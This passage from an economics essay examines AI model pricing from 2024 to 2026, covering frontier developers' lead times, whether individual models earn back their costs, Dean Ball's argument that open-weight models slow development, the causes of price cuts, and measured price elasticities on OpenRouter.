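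A 12-month lead is also long by 2026 standards. Mozilla estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones in the length of task they can complete, and cites Epoch AI's figure of a four-month average lag. After the release of Kimi K3, Lambert put the gap at three to five months. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and more likely six.

With a four-month lead, the developer in the example earns $2.4 billion before cheap rivals catch up. If it then has to cut its price by 40 per cent, it needs another 13 months to earn the remaining $2.6 billion, or 17 months in all. Market growth could shorten that time. On OpenRouter, growth almost made up for the share of revenue that frontier models lost in their first year.

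A developer's lead over other expensive models may be even shorter. The website LMArena ranks models by users' votes. In *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, a Chinese article on shrinking leads, 心怡 (2026) counted 21 changes at the top of LMArena's ranking in 39 months. The average stay at the top was under two months and the longest was five. So some of the pressure on margins would remain even if nobody sold a cheap model.

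### Whether single models earn back their cost

GPT-5 did much worse than the model in the example, earning only $2 billion in gross profit after $5 billion of earlier research. Sevilla and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI spent $1 billion on staff to run and sell its products, $0.5 billion on sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion on legal, office and administrative costs. These expenses used up almost all the gross profit before any spending on research, and the estimated margin after them ranges from -30 to 10 per cent. OpenAI had also agreed to pay Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue.

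These figures include a March 2026 revision, in which the researchers raised their estimate of running costs after people familiar with OpenAI's finances gave them new information. They also lowered their estimate of marketing costs, because the earlier one had included computing for users who don't pay.

GPT-5's gross margin of about 30 per cent covers both paying and non-paying users. If non-paying users accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the $4 billion in running costs, serving paying customers cost $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion, and the margin on those customers alone was 60 to 67 per cent, close to the figure in the example. A developer under pressure could improve its overall margin by limiting free use, though it would lose some future subscribers.

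How much of OpenAI's research spending to count as a cost of GPT-5 is a matter of judgement. OpenAI spent an estimated $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and GPT-5 benefited from work on earlier reasoning models and from experiments that failed. Sevilla and colleagues counted only spending from the four months between the releases of o3, an earlier model, and GPT-5. Counting a longer period would increase the loss on GPT-5, while spreading the cost across later models would reduce it.

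Amodei has argued that each model can be profitable even while the company that builds them loses money. In an August 2025 interview with John Collison, he illustrated this with an example that treats each model as a separate company.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $0.1 billion | Loss of $0.1 billion |
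| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $8 billion |

Each model brings in twice what it cost to train, but the company's loss grows about tenfold in a year because the next model costs ten times as much. Amodei sees two ways this can end. Developers may become unable to make models any larger, which would leave a large and very profitable business. Or models may stop improving, in which case the developer loses what it spent on the last one and returns to a smaller business.

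Amodei called the example cartoonish and left out running costs, which determine whether a model earns back its training cost. A model that brings in twice its training cost breaks even at a gross margin of 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, which Anthropic projected for itself in December 2025 according to Sevilla and colleagues, the first model would return only $80 million of the $100 million spent on it. At 60 per cent it would return $120 million, but a 40 per cent price cut would reduce that to $40 million if usage and running costs stayed the same. GPT-5's revenue was 1.2 times the research spending attributed to it, so it would have needed an 83 per cent gross margin to break even in four months.

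Collison suggested models were paying back their costs in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to make any specific claim, though he said the business looked very viable when judged model by model.

Figures from 2026 are more favourable to him. A commenter on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded 70 per cent. At that margin, the first model in Amodei's example would return $140 million. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's October prospectus put the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, so it no longer fits the description of a company that loses money even though its models are profitable. Neither figure measures how long any one model took to recover its cost.

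According to the same post, if outside funding stopped completely, developers would go on selling their existing models, since customers pay more than those models cost to run. They would eventually earn enough to improve them, but the improvements would come slowly enough for each new model to recover its cost. A shortage of money would then delay more capable models.

### Dean Ball's case that open weights slow development

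Dean Ball was an AI adviser in the Trump White House before he became head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he said that developers recoup a large part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. This is much the same pattern as in the payback example. He was complaining about government delays to releases, which use up some of those months.

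On 17 July, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Ball applied the same reasoning to open models. He wrote that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" and that they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending (post reproduced in onusoz, 2026). He was surprised that people who call themselves accelerationists welcomed open models.

According to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), Ball responded to critics by distinguishing adoption, or how quickly capable AI reaches people, from development, or how quickly the best available capability improves. He considered open models about as good as closed ones for adoption, but thought they seriously slowed development. If a free model soon matches every expensive one, he reasoned, investors have little reason to put billions into the next training run.

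Ball wrote that if open weights dominated, governments would probably end up paying for AI instead and providing it as a public good. He called this outcome "full AI communism" and attributed it to China's own proposals. He recalled that while he was in government, people had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups would train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

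Ball works at OpenAI, which competes with open models, and several critics dismissed his post for that reason. Mowshowitz considers the post consistent with what Ball was writing before he joined the company. Readers can judge the argument without knowing his motives.

The word "inherently" is the weakest part of the argument, because open weights reduce a rival's margin only if the model is good enough and cheap enough to use. Ball doubted in the same post that K3 was cheap to run. On Artificial Analysis' tests, K3 cost only about 10 per cent less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be unlikely to force OpenAI to cut prices by 40 per cent. Mowshowitz wrote that for much of his own use he would pay ten times the base cost of slightly older models for Sol or Claude Fable. Developers with customers like him can keep a high margin as long as they stay ahead.

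The forecast about governments also weakens the conclusion about speed. If states replace private investors, development slows only if the states spend less money or spend it less effectively. The lobbying that Ball described is evidence that some people want public money, but not that private money would run out.

### Three replies

Lambert thinks Ball is right about the economics and disagrees mainly about whether slower development is desirable. He expects lower profits and valuations to delay the most transformative models, though he still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to rank among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes this outcome because people would have more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring, and more organisations would have a say in how the technology develops.

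The two differ slightly on adoption as well. Lambert argues that open models spread more slowly at first, because each business has to build its own specialised tools with them, while the leading developers sell finished products. He thinks open models could spread further over a longer period. He also wants American companies to keep making the best models, and expects them to because American capital markets are larger. If cheap models discourage investors as much as he says, they will reduce that advantage.

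In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) disputes the economics, arguing that when one product becomes a commodity, value moves to the products around it and investment continues. The free operating system Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies then built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. In AI, he expects value to move to data, distribution, applications and the work of fitting models into businesses. He adds that a public good doesn't need a public provider, and gives open-source software as an example.

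心怡 points out that Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and cloud services, so they benefit when models are cheap and people use them more. In July 2026, both companies backed an open letter, published by Nvidia's chief executive, in favour of open weights. OpenAI signed it within a day, despite its interest in high model prices.

However, Stout's argument answers Ball's only if the companies that gain spend enough of their gains on training frontier models. A cloud company might do so to attract customers, or it might run other people's open models and build more data centres. Both would raise capital spending, but only the first would pay for a more capable model. Mowshowitz considers a similar comparison with Android, which Google provides to other companies, and doubts such an arrangement could support AI spending on its current scale.

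Stout also accuses Ball of contradicting himself by treating the frontier as both valuable and unable to attract investment. He argues that if customers still pay for better models, free ones are little threat, and if they stop paying, the improvement wasn't worth its price. But a lead can be valuable and still be too short to recover the cost of development. In the payback example, the model earns $0.6 billion a month in gross profit, yet a four-month lead covers less than half of that cost. Customers might never get a successor, even if they would have been willing to pay for the model over a year.

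Neil Chilson, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, objected to Ball's measure of speed. Chizhik reports that he argued open models slow AI down only if speed means the pace of model development. Someone who also counts how quickly people use AI to solve problems may reach the opposite conclusion. Chilson and Ball could therefore agree on the facts about profits and investment and still disagree about whether open models accelerate AI.

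Chizhik groups Chilson with Krish Ray, a software developer who suggested that distributing capable AI widely may be the most effective way to speed up progress. If Ray meant progress in building better models, he was making a factual claim about the effects of adoption. Ball accepted the argument in the short term but argued that the supply of capital would matter more in the long term.

Mowshowitz partly agrees with both positions. Open releases let other developers build on published work and catch up, and he believes this sped up progress at the frontier in the past. They also reduce the financial reward for innovation, and he thinks this effect would probably outweigh the first if the law required developers to publish their frontier models. Without such a law, developers can keep their best models closed for as long as their lead is profitable.

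Spending data can help with the factual disputes, but Ball's claim is about what developers would have spent without open models. Even if capital spending rises after a release like K3's, it might have risen faster without the release.

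## Why prices fell between 2024 and 2026

Prices fell steeply between 2024 and 2026, but the cost of running AI models also fell. How much the price cuts reduced developers' margins depends on how much of the cuts resulted from competition with cheaper rivals.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, uses an example to explain how costs set prices in a commodity market. Three suppliers can each produce 10 units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Customers want 25 units, so they need some from the most expensive supplier, and the price settles at $20. If customers still want 25 units, either of two changes would lower the price to $15.

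| | Price | Cheapest supplier's cost | Cheapest supplier's profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original market | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| A new supplier offers 10 units that cost it $12 each | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Every supplier's cost falls by $5 | $15 | $5 | $10 |

The new supplier halves the cheapest supplier's profit, while the general fall in costs leaves that profit unchanged. In practice, both causes lower prices together. A developer that finds a cheaper way to run its models can keep part of the saving, but competition forces it to pass on more than a monopolist would. Arrow's monopolist cut its price by $1 when its cost fell by $2.

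### From DeepSeek V2 to GPT-6.2

The first price war took place in China. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at about $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. OpenAI's original GPT-4 cost $30 and $60, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. Within weeks of V2's release, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July that he hadn't meant to start a price war and had set prices slightly above cost.

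R1 followed in January 2025. At the time, OpenAI was charging about 27 times as much for o1-preview, a reasoning model it had released four months earlier. The largest cuts by American developers came later, mostly in the summer and autumn of 2026. The data scientist Max Woolf lists these cuts by date in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

| Date | Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Comparison |
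|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek V2 | $0.14 | $0.28 | GPT-4: $30 and $60 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | o1-preview: $15 and $60 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI o3 | $2 | $8 | Same model before: $10 and $40 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 | Claude Opus 4: $15 and $75 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | New model |
| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | Same model before: $1 and $6 |
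| 21 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | Same model before: $5 and $30 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $4 and $20 |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Claude Opus 5: $5 and $25 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Claude Fable 5.1: $10 and $50 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 and $50 |

A lower price per token doesn't always buy the same quality. Woolf called GPT-6 Sol a dud, and OpenAI replaced it after a week with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same input and output prices. He found the replacement comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than four weeks earlier at five times the price.

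Customers' average costs fell along with the list prices. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, showing that the average cost per token in October was 43 per cent of its April level. This average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so it probably overstates how much the price of any given model fell.

By November, price rises were almost as common as cuts. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) counted 129 cuts and 123 rises among the 374 paid models on the marketplace. Open-weight models accounted for 96 per cent of the changes, and many moved back and forth between the same prices. Only six of the 196 closed models changed price. None of these were Anthropic's, which had kept the same prices since the count began in August; Anthropic lowers prices mainly by launching a cheaper successor. Google also planned to raise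 the price of Gemini 4 Argon to $4 and $20 on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

### What made models cheaper to run

Part of the saving comes from sparser models, which, like R1, use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Willison (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, and V4 Pro 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. V4 Pro is 2.4 times as large as R1 but needs only about a third more computation per token. Sparsity saves less on memory, because the chips still have to hold the whole model, and a host needs many customers to spread the cost of that memory.

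Reusing stored context saves even more computation when a model works as an agent, carrying out a job in many steps. At every step the model needs the instructions, the earlier conversation and the results so far. The developer stores the model's earlier computation on this text in a cache and reads it back, so the model doesn't have to process all the text again. Developers charge separately for storing new text and for reading it back.

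*Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) lists the prices needed to calculate the cost of, for example, a programming job that reads 3.5 million stored tokens in total, stores 100,000 new ones and generates 40,000.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stored tokens | $1.75 | $0.70 |
| Storing new tokens | $0.63 | $0.50 |
| Generating output | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Total | $3.38 | $2.00 |

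In this example, the bill falls by 41 per cent, although input and output prices fell by only 20 per cent. The bill falls further because Anthropic cut the price of reading stored context by 60 per cent, and those reads made up about half the original cost.

Woolf puts cached reads at 96 to 99 per cent of spending on coding agents. He concludes that when Anthropic cut the price of these reads by 75 per cent for Fable 5.1, the model became 70 to 75 per cent cheaper to use. That share is plausible for tokens but seems too high for spending. Cached reads make up 96 per cent of the tokens in the example, but cutting their price on Fable by 75 per cent lowers the bill by only 39 per cent, from $6.75 to $4.13. If the job read four times as many cached tokens, they would make up 99 per cent of all tokens, and the saving would still be only 61 per cent.

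DeepSeek cut the price of reading cached (stored) text before OpenAI and Anthropic did. When it launched V4 Flash in April, it charged 2 per cent of the model's input price for cached text. OpenAI and Anthropic were still charging 10 per cent on most models in July, and by the end of September they charged 5 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5. VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat* attributes DeepSeek's low prices largely to how it designed its models and hardware around the cache.

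Better software also gets more work out of each chip. OpenAI describes sending requests to whichever machines have spare capacity, rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips, and using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens in the time it would normally take to produce one.

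Newer chips probably contributed less to the July 2026 price cuts than they will to any later ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* predicted that these chips would become more common in data centres towards the end of the year and produce perhaps ten times as many tokens for the same electricity. Nvidia claims a further tenfold gain for its Vera Rubin generation. A developer that expects such gains might cut prices in advance and accept a thin margin for a few months.

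The cost of a task also falls when a model uses fewer tokens to finish it. Anthropic attributes part of Opus 5.5's lower cost per task to this, but the trend hasn't been steady. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 per cent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices, as The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* points out.

Some prices were low because the service was worse. In May 2025, Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much as DeepSeek for R1 but responded 25 seconds sooner, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek debrief 128 days later*. DeepSeek also limited the text R1 could handle at once to 64,000 tokens, which made it less useful for large programming jobs. These limits let DeepSeek serve R1 with few chips and made its price a poor guide to what other developers would have had to spend to offer their usual service.

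### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

Both companies attributed their cuts to efficiency. When OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 per cent in June 2025, an employee thanked the engineers who had optimised the system, according to Willison's *o3 price drop*. The model hadn't changed, so a smaller or sparser design cannot explain the cut.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the July price cuts as savings passed on to customers and gives figures for two of those savings. Rewritten chip software reduced the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent, and better speculative decoding made generating tokens more than 15 per cent more efficient. If the two gains are independent and combine fully, they reduce the running cost by about 30 per cent, much less than the 80 per cent by which OpenAI cut Luna's price.

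If those were the only savings, OpenAI now earns 20 cents for work that earned it a dollar at Luna's launch, while running Luna costs 70 per cent of what it did. OpenAI then breaks even only if that work originally cost it less than 29 cents, a gross margin of at least 71 per cent. That is possible, since SemiAnalysis estimated a margin above 70 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7, but the price cut would then have used up most of the margin. Alternatively, OpenAI may have made other large savings. It wrote that load balancing alone had "dramatically reduced" costs, but gave no figure.

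Efficiency alone also does not easily explain which prices OpenAI chose to cut. The improvement in speculative decoding was to Sol's small guessing model, yet OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged in July. It cut Sol's price three weeks later as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November, and the lower price still applied at the end of November.

Anthropic's explanation for Opus 5.5 fits its prices better. The company said the new model was priced lower because it needed less computing power than Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving at 40 per cent on typical work. A new model design and cheaper caching could plausibly save that much without reducing Anthropic's margin. The company also raised customers' usage limits, which suggests it had spare computing capacity. Neither company published its running costs, so outsiders can't confirm either account.

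Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also indicated he is willing to accept lower margins. He said in a podcast, quoted in Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*, that OpenAI would have enough usage to afford to train models without being a "gigantically high-margin business".

### Evidence of pressure from rivals

OpenAI cut Luna's price two weeks after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Developers often wait months after a launch before cutting a price, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), but OpenAI waited only three weeks. Luna's running costs probably didn't fall by four fifths in that time. OpenAI may have learned of earlier savings too late to reflect them in the launch price, or it may have started with a high price to see what customers would pay.

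Woolf points to a chart that OpenAI published with the price cut, which compares models by quality and cost per task. He reads it as showing that Luna, at its original price, would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' tests support him on cost. At launch, Luna scored higher than V4 Pro but cost about five times as much per task. OpenAI cut all three of Luna's token prices by 80 per cent, which brought the cost of the same work down to about $0.04, the same as on V4 Pro. A developer that was only passing on savings would have been unlikely to arrive at the same cost as its competitor.

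The match ended the next day, when DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash. According to a chart Willison described, it scored 50 to Luna's 51 on the same kind of test and cost about $0.028 per task.

Anthropic dropped a planned price increase at about the same time. It had launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June at temporary prices of $2 and $10, and on 10 August it made them permanent. The company had intended to charge more for the same model, though its running costs may have fallen in those six weeks. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at half its predecessor's price, according to CCTV Finance, a Chinese state broadcaster's business service. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked the cuts to customers who were limiting their AI use and trying cheaper Chinese models.

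The most capable models kept their prices at first, with Sol staying at $5 and $30 until late August and Fable at $10 and $50 until November. Competition from cheap rivals explains this pattern better than falling costs do, because those rivals competed most closely with the smaller models. Better chips and software lower the cost of running large models as well as small ones, so falling costs alone would probably have reduced prices across the range. However, Fable did become considerably cheaper for long programming jobs in September, when Anthropic cut the price of stored context but left the list price unchanged.

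In November, the developers of the most capable models were also competing with each other on price. Fable 5.2 cost 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*) and achieved record benchmark scores (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). By the end of the month, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2. The closest substitute for each was another expensive closed model, so competition from DeepSeek and Moonshot was at most an indirect cause of these lower prices.

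OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, called this a price war that was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. He told Nolan (*What AI slowdown?*, 2026) that they were cutting the prices of expensive models and also offering cheaper ones, which businesses were moving to.

Thompson explains high prices differently. In July he argued that his commodity example did not yet apply, because customers wanted more computing power than the developers had. In his view, this shortage let OpenAI and Anthropic charge far more than their running costs, which made Chinese models look cheap by comparison. He doubted that those models cost less to run. If he was right, prices and margins would fall as new data centres opened, even without a cheap rival.

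A capacity shortage is consistent with the high margin Luna may have had at launch, and added capacity is consistent with Anthropic's decision to raise usage limits in September. But changes in capacity don't explain a fivefold price cut in three weeks. Cheap rivals also put less pressure on prices during a shortage, because a developer that can already sell all its capacity gains little by cutting prices. It would cut them mainly if it feared losing customers for good or expected to have more capacity soon.

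DeepSeek may also have been selling at a thin margin or a loss. Earlier in the year it had made a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro permanent, leaving its prices at $0.435 and $0.87. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* credits efficient engineering for much of DeepSeek's advantage, but adds that the company had just raised more than $7 billion and could afford to subsidise its prices. The effect on OpenAI's revenue is the same whether the low prices come from efficiency or subsidy, but a subsidy would probably last only as long as DeepSeek's investors tolerate it.

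### Prices at constant capability

List prices understate progress when a cheaper model does the work of an older, more expensive one. Researchers therefore pick a test score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a 280-fold fall, or about 19-fold a year.

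Thinner margins can explain only a small part of a 280-fold fall in price. If the original seller had a gross margin of 80 per cent, it could have cut its price to a fifth before losing money on each request. The remaining 56-fold reduction would have to come from lower running costs, unless the later sellers were losing money. Even with an original margin of 95 per cent, running costs would have had to fall 14-fold.

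How fast prices fell depends heavily on the test. In March 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI examined six benchmarks and found that the price per token of reaching a given score had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. That November, *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, estimated a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. It measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

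They also tried to separate the causes by looking only at open-weight models, because competition among hosts keeps the prices of those models close to their running costs. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold price reduction a year to better models and software. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 a year for cheaper chips, thinner margins and any other causes. The method works less well if hosts temporarily sell below cost, or if open and closed models improve at different rates.

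These long-run figures cannot show how a particular developer's margin changed in a particular month. For example, by the end of July, OpenAI's Luna matched the test score of GPT-5.4, the company's flagship in March 2026, at one twelfth of the token price. Luna launched at 40% of GPT-5.4's price, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks later. The launch price reflected a new model that was probably much cheaper to run. The later cut applied to the same model, but a price series records both drops as the same kind of progress, even if most of the later cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

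## How customers respond to cheaper models

After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, it needed customers to use five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue from the model. The extra use could come from people finding more work for a cheaper model or from people switching from another developer's model. A cheaper rival hurts an established developer less if low prices enlarge the market, and more if the established developer's customers can easily switch.

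### Price elasticity

Price elasticity, written ε, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε is the same at every price, a price change multiplies use by (new price / old price)^(−ε). Revenue is price times use, so the change multiplies revenue by (new price / old price)^(1 − ε). A price cut therefore raises revenue if ε is above 1 and lowers it if ε is below 1.

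After a price cut, gross profit is harder to maintain than revenue, because running costs rise with use. If a developer cuts the price of a batch of tokens from $1 to 20 cents, and the batch still costs 10 cents to run, usage must grow to five times its original level to maintain revenue and nine times to maintain gross profit.

| After an 80% price cut | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 3.6 times as much | 5.9 times as much |
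| Revenue | Falls by 28% | Rises by 17% |
| Gross profit if running cost stays at 10 cents | Falls by 60% | Falls by 35% |
| Gross profit if running cost halves to 5 cents | Falls by 40% | Falls by 2% |

The developer used to keep 90 cents on each batch and now keeps 10, so it needs nine times as much use to make the same gross profit. If the running cost also halves, it needs only six times as much.

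A developer gains more use from a price cut if its rivals leave their prices unchanged, because it also attracts their customers. For example, halving its price might multiply its use by 2.5 and raise its revenue by 25 per cent. If all its rivals then matched the cut, customers would no longer have a price reason to switch, and the developer's use might end up only 1.5 times the original level, leaving its revenue 25 per cent lower than before the cut. Estimates of price elasticity therefore mean little unless it is clear whose price changed.

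### Measured elasticities

Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so a simple comparison of models makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at different prices. They used 32,539 daily observations and controlled for each host's speed and the length of text it accepts.

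The estimated elasticity was 0.55 without correcting for differences between models and 1.08 after correcting for them. It was 1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. The standard error of that last estimate is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, a range that includes both elasticities in the table.

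The elasticity of the whole market must be lower, because much of this response is customers moving between hosts of the same model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a general fall in prices is unlikely to increase total spending in the short run. They don't rule out a larger response over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

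The question is whether AI exhibits the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. If competition keeps prices equal to running costs, total spending measures how much computing customers use. A price elasticity of demand above 1 would then mean that more efficient models increase the demand for computing.

OpenRouter's *State of AI*, written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found a much weaker relationship. Models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. Like the 0.55 estimate, this one compares different models, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one developer cut its price.

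A promotion on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026 came closer to an experiment. It halved the prices of Luna and of Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model. OpenAI's own cuts on 30 July brought the total discount to 90 per cent on Luna and 60 per cent on Terra. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose by 11 per cent. At those discounts, customers spent about 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra, which implies price elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9.

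These figures probably exaggerate the effect of price. OpenAI launched all three models on 9 July, so the period before the promotion includes days when few customers had tried them. When the promotion ended, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled, yet their combined daily use over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the promotion. Customers were evidently still adopting the models for reasons other than the discount.

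Luna and Terra's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points during the promotion, and about three quarters of that gain came from other developers' shares. Most of those developers still sold slightly more tokens than before because the market was growing, but Anthropic didn't.

### Growth and market share on OpenRouter

Over a longer period, cheap models gained a large share of the OpenRouter marketplace, while use of the leading American developers' models also grew. Taboga estimated weekly use at three dates, counting the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI separately from everyone else's.

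| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US developers | All other models | Four developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Total use had reached 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. The four developers' volume grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months, but that of all other models grew more than 200-fold. The four developers' share therefore fell, and almost all of the drop happened in the last six months. Their share had hardly changed a year after DeepSeek released R1, so one cheap and capable model was not enough to draw customers away.

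If the four developers had kept 62 per cent of the market in July, they would have sold 36 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion. The difference of 23 trillion overstates the sales they lost to cheaper rivals, because customers would not have bought all of those tokens at the four developers' prices. Cheap tokens also bring in much less money. In mid-2025, open models accounted for about 21 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter but only 4 per cent of revenue.

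Falling prices can explain only part of the growth in use on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 per cent a year, or about sixfold in 18 months. If that alone had caused total use to grow 109-fold, the price elasticity would be 2.6, well above the short-run estimates. Models also became able to do more kinds of work, and agents use many tokens on each job. OpenRouter also gained customers, some of whom had probably bought the same models elsewhere.

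Customers also use some of their savings to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter was roughly constant during 2025, even though the price of a given level of capability fell steeply. Even so, at the end of the year, 90 per cent of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index where the best model scored more than 0.7.

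The average price per token on Vercel's service fell by more than half between April and October 2026. Vercel found that spending rose as the price fell. For spending to rise over those six months, token use must have grown more than 2.3-fold.

OpenRouter handles less than 1 per cent of the market, and many of its customers are start-ups and app developers, who switch models readily. Its data leave out large companies' negotiated contracts, ChatGPT and other consumer products, and open models that people run on their own machines. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have thoroughly tested a model in their own systems to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. The four developers' share of the whole market is therefore probably well above 23 per cent.

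Demirer and colleagues also looked at how use of existing models changed in the 20 days after a new one was released. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and had little effect on other developers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model well short of the frontier, gained many users that month without visibly reducing the use of any other leading model. However, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the revenue share that a frontier model loses over a full year to newer models from other developers. Both findings can be true if a cheap model first attracts new work, which its rivals then never get.

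### Why many customers keep paying more

In 2025 many customers apparently paid far more than they needed to. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens, although open models scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones (15.66 per cent). Nagle and Yue's average prices for the summer show a larger gap of about eightfold, at $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Taboga's summary combines the sixfold ratio with these dollar prices, which don't match it.

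Some customers were using closed models that scored lower on tests and cost more than open ones. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that replacing every such closed model with a cheaper, higher-scoring open one would have cut total weekly spending on OpenRouter by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement. Applying the middle estimate to the whole market gave a saving of $24.8 billion a year.

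That figure is probably too high, because Nagle and Yue compare prices per token rather than per task. If open models need 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens, as Nous Research found, an eightfold difference in price per token becomes a twofold to about fivefold difference per task. The calculation also applies OpenRouter's pattern of use to a market more than a hundred times as large. Nagle and Yue interpret the result as a measure of how much customers value things not reflected in benchmarks or prices.

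They also calculated that customers across the whole market would pay only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more a year if open models didn't exist, partly because some small closed models cost little more than open ones. Much of the pressure on expensive models could therefore come from the cheaper models that the same developers sell.

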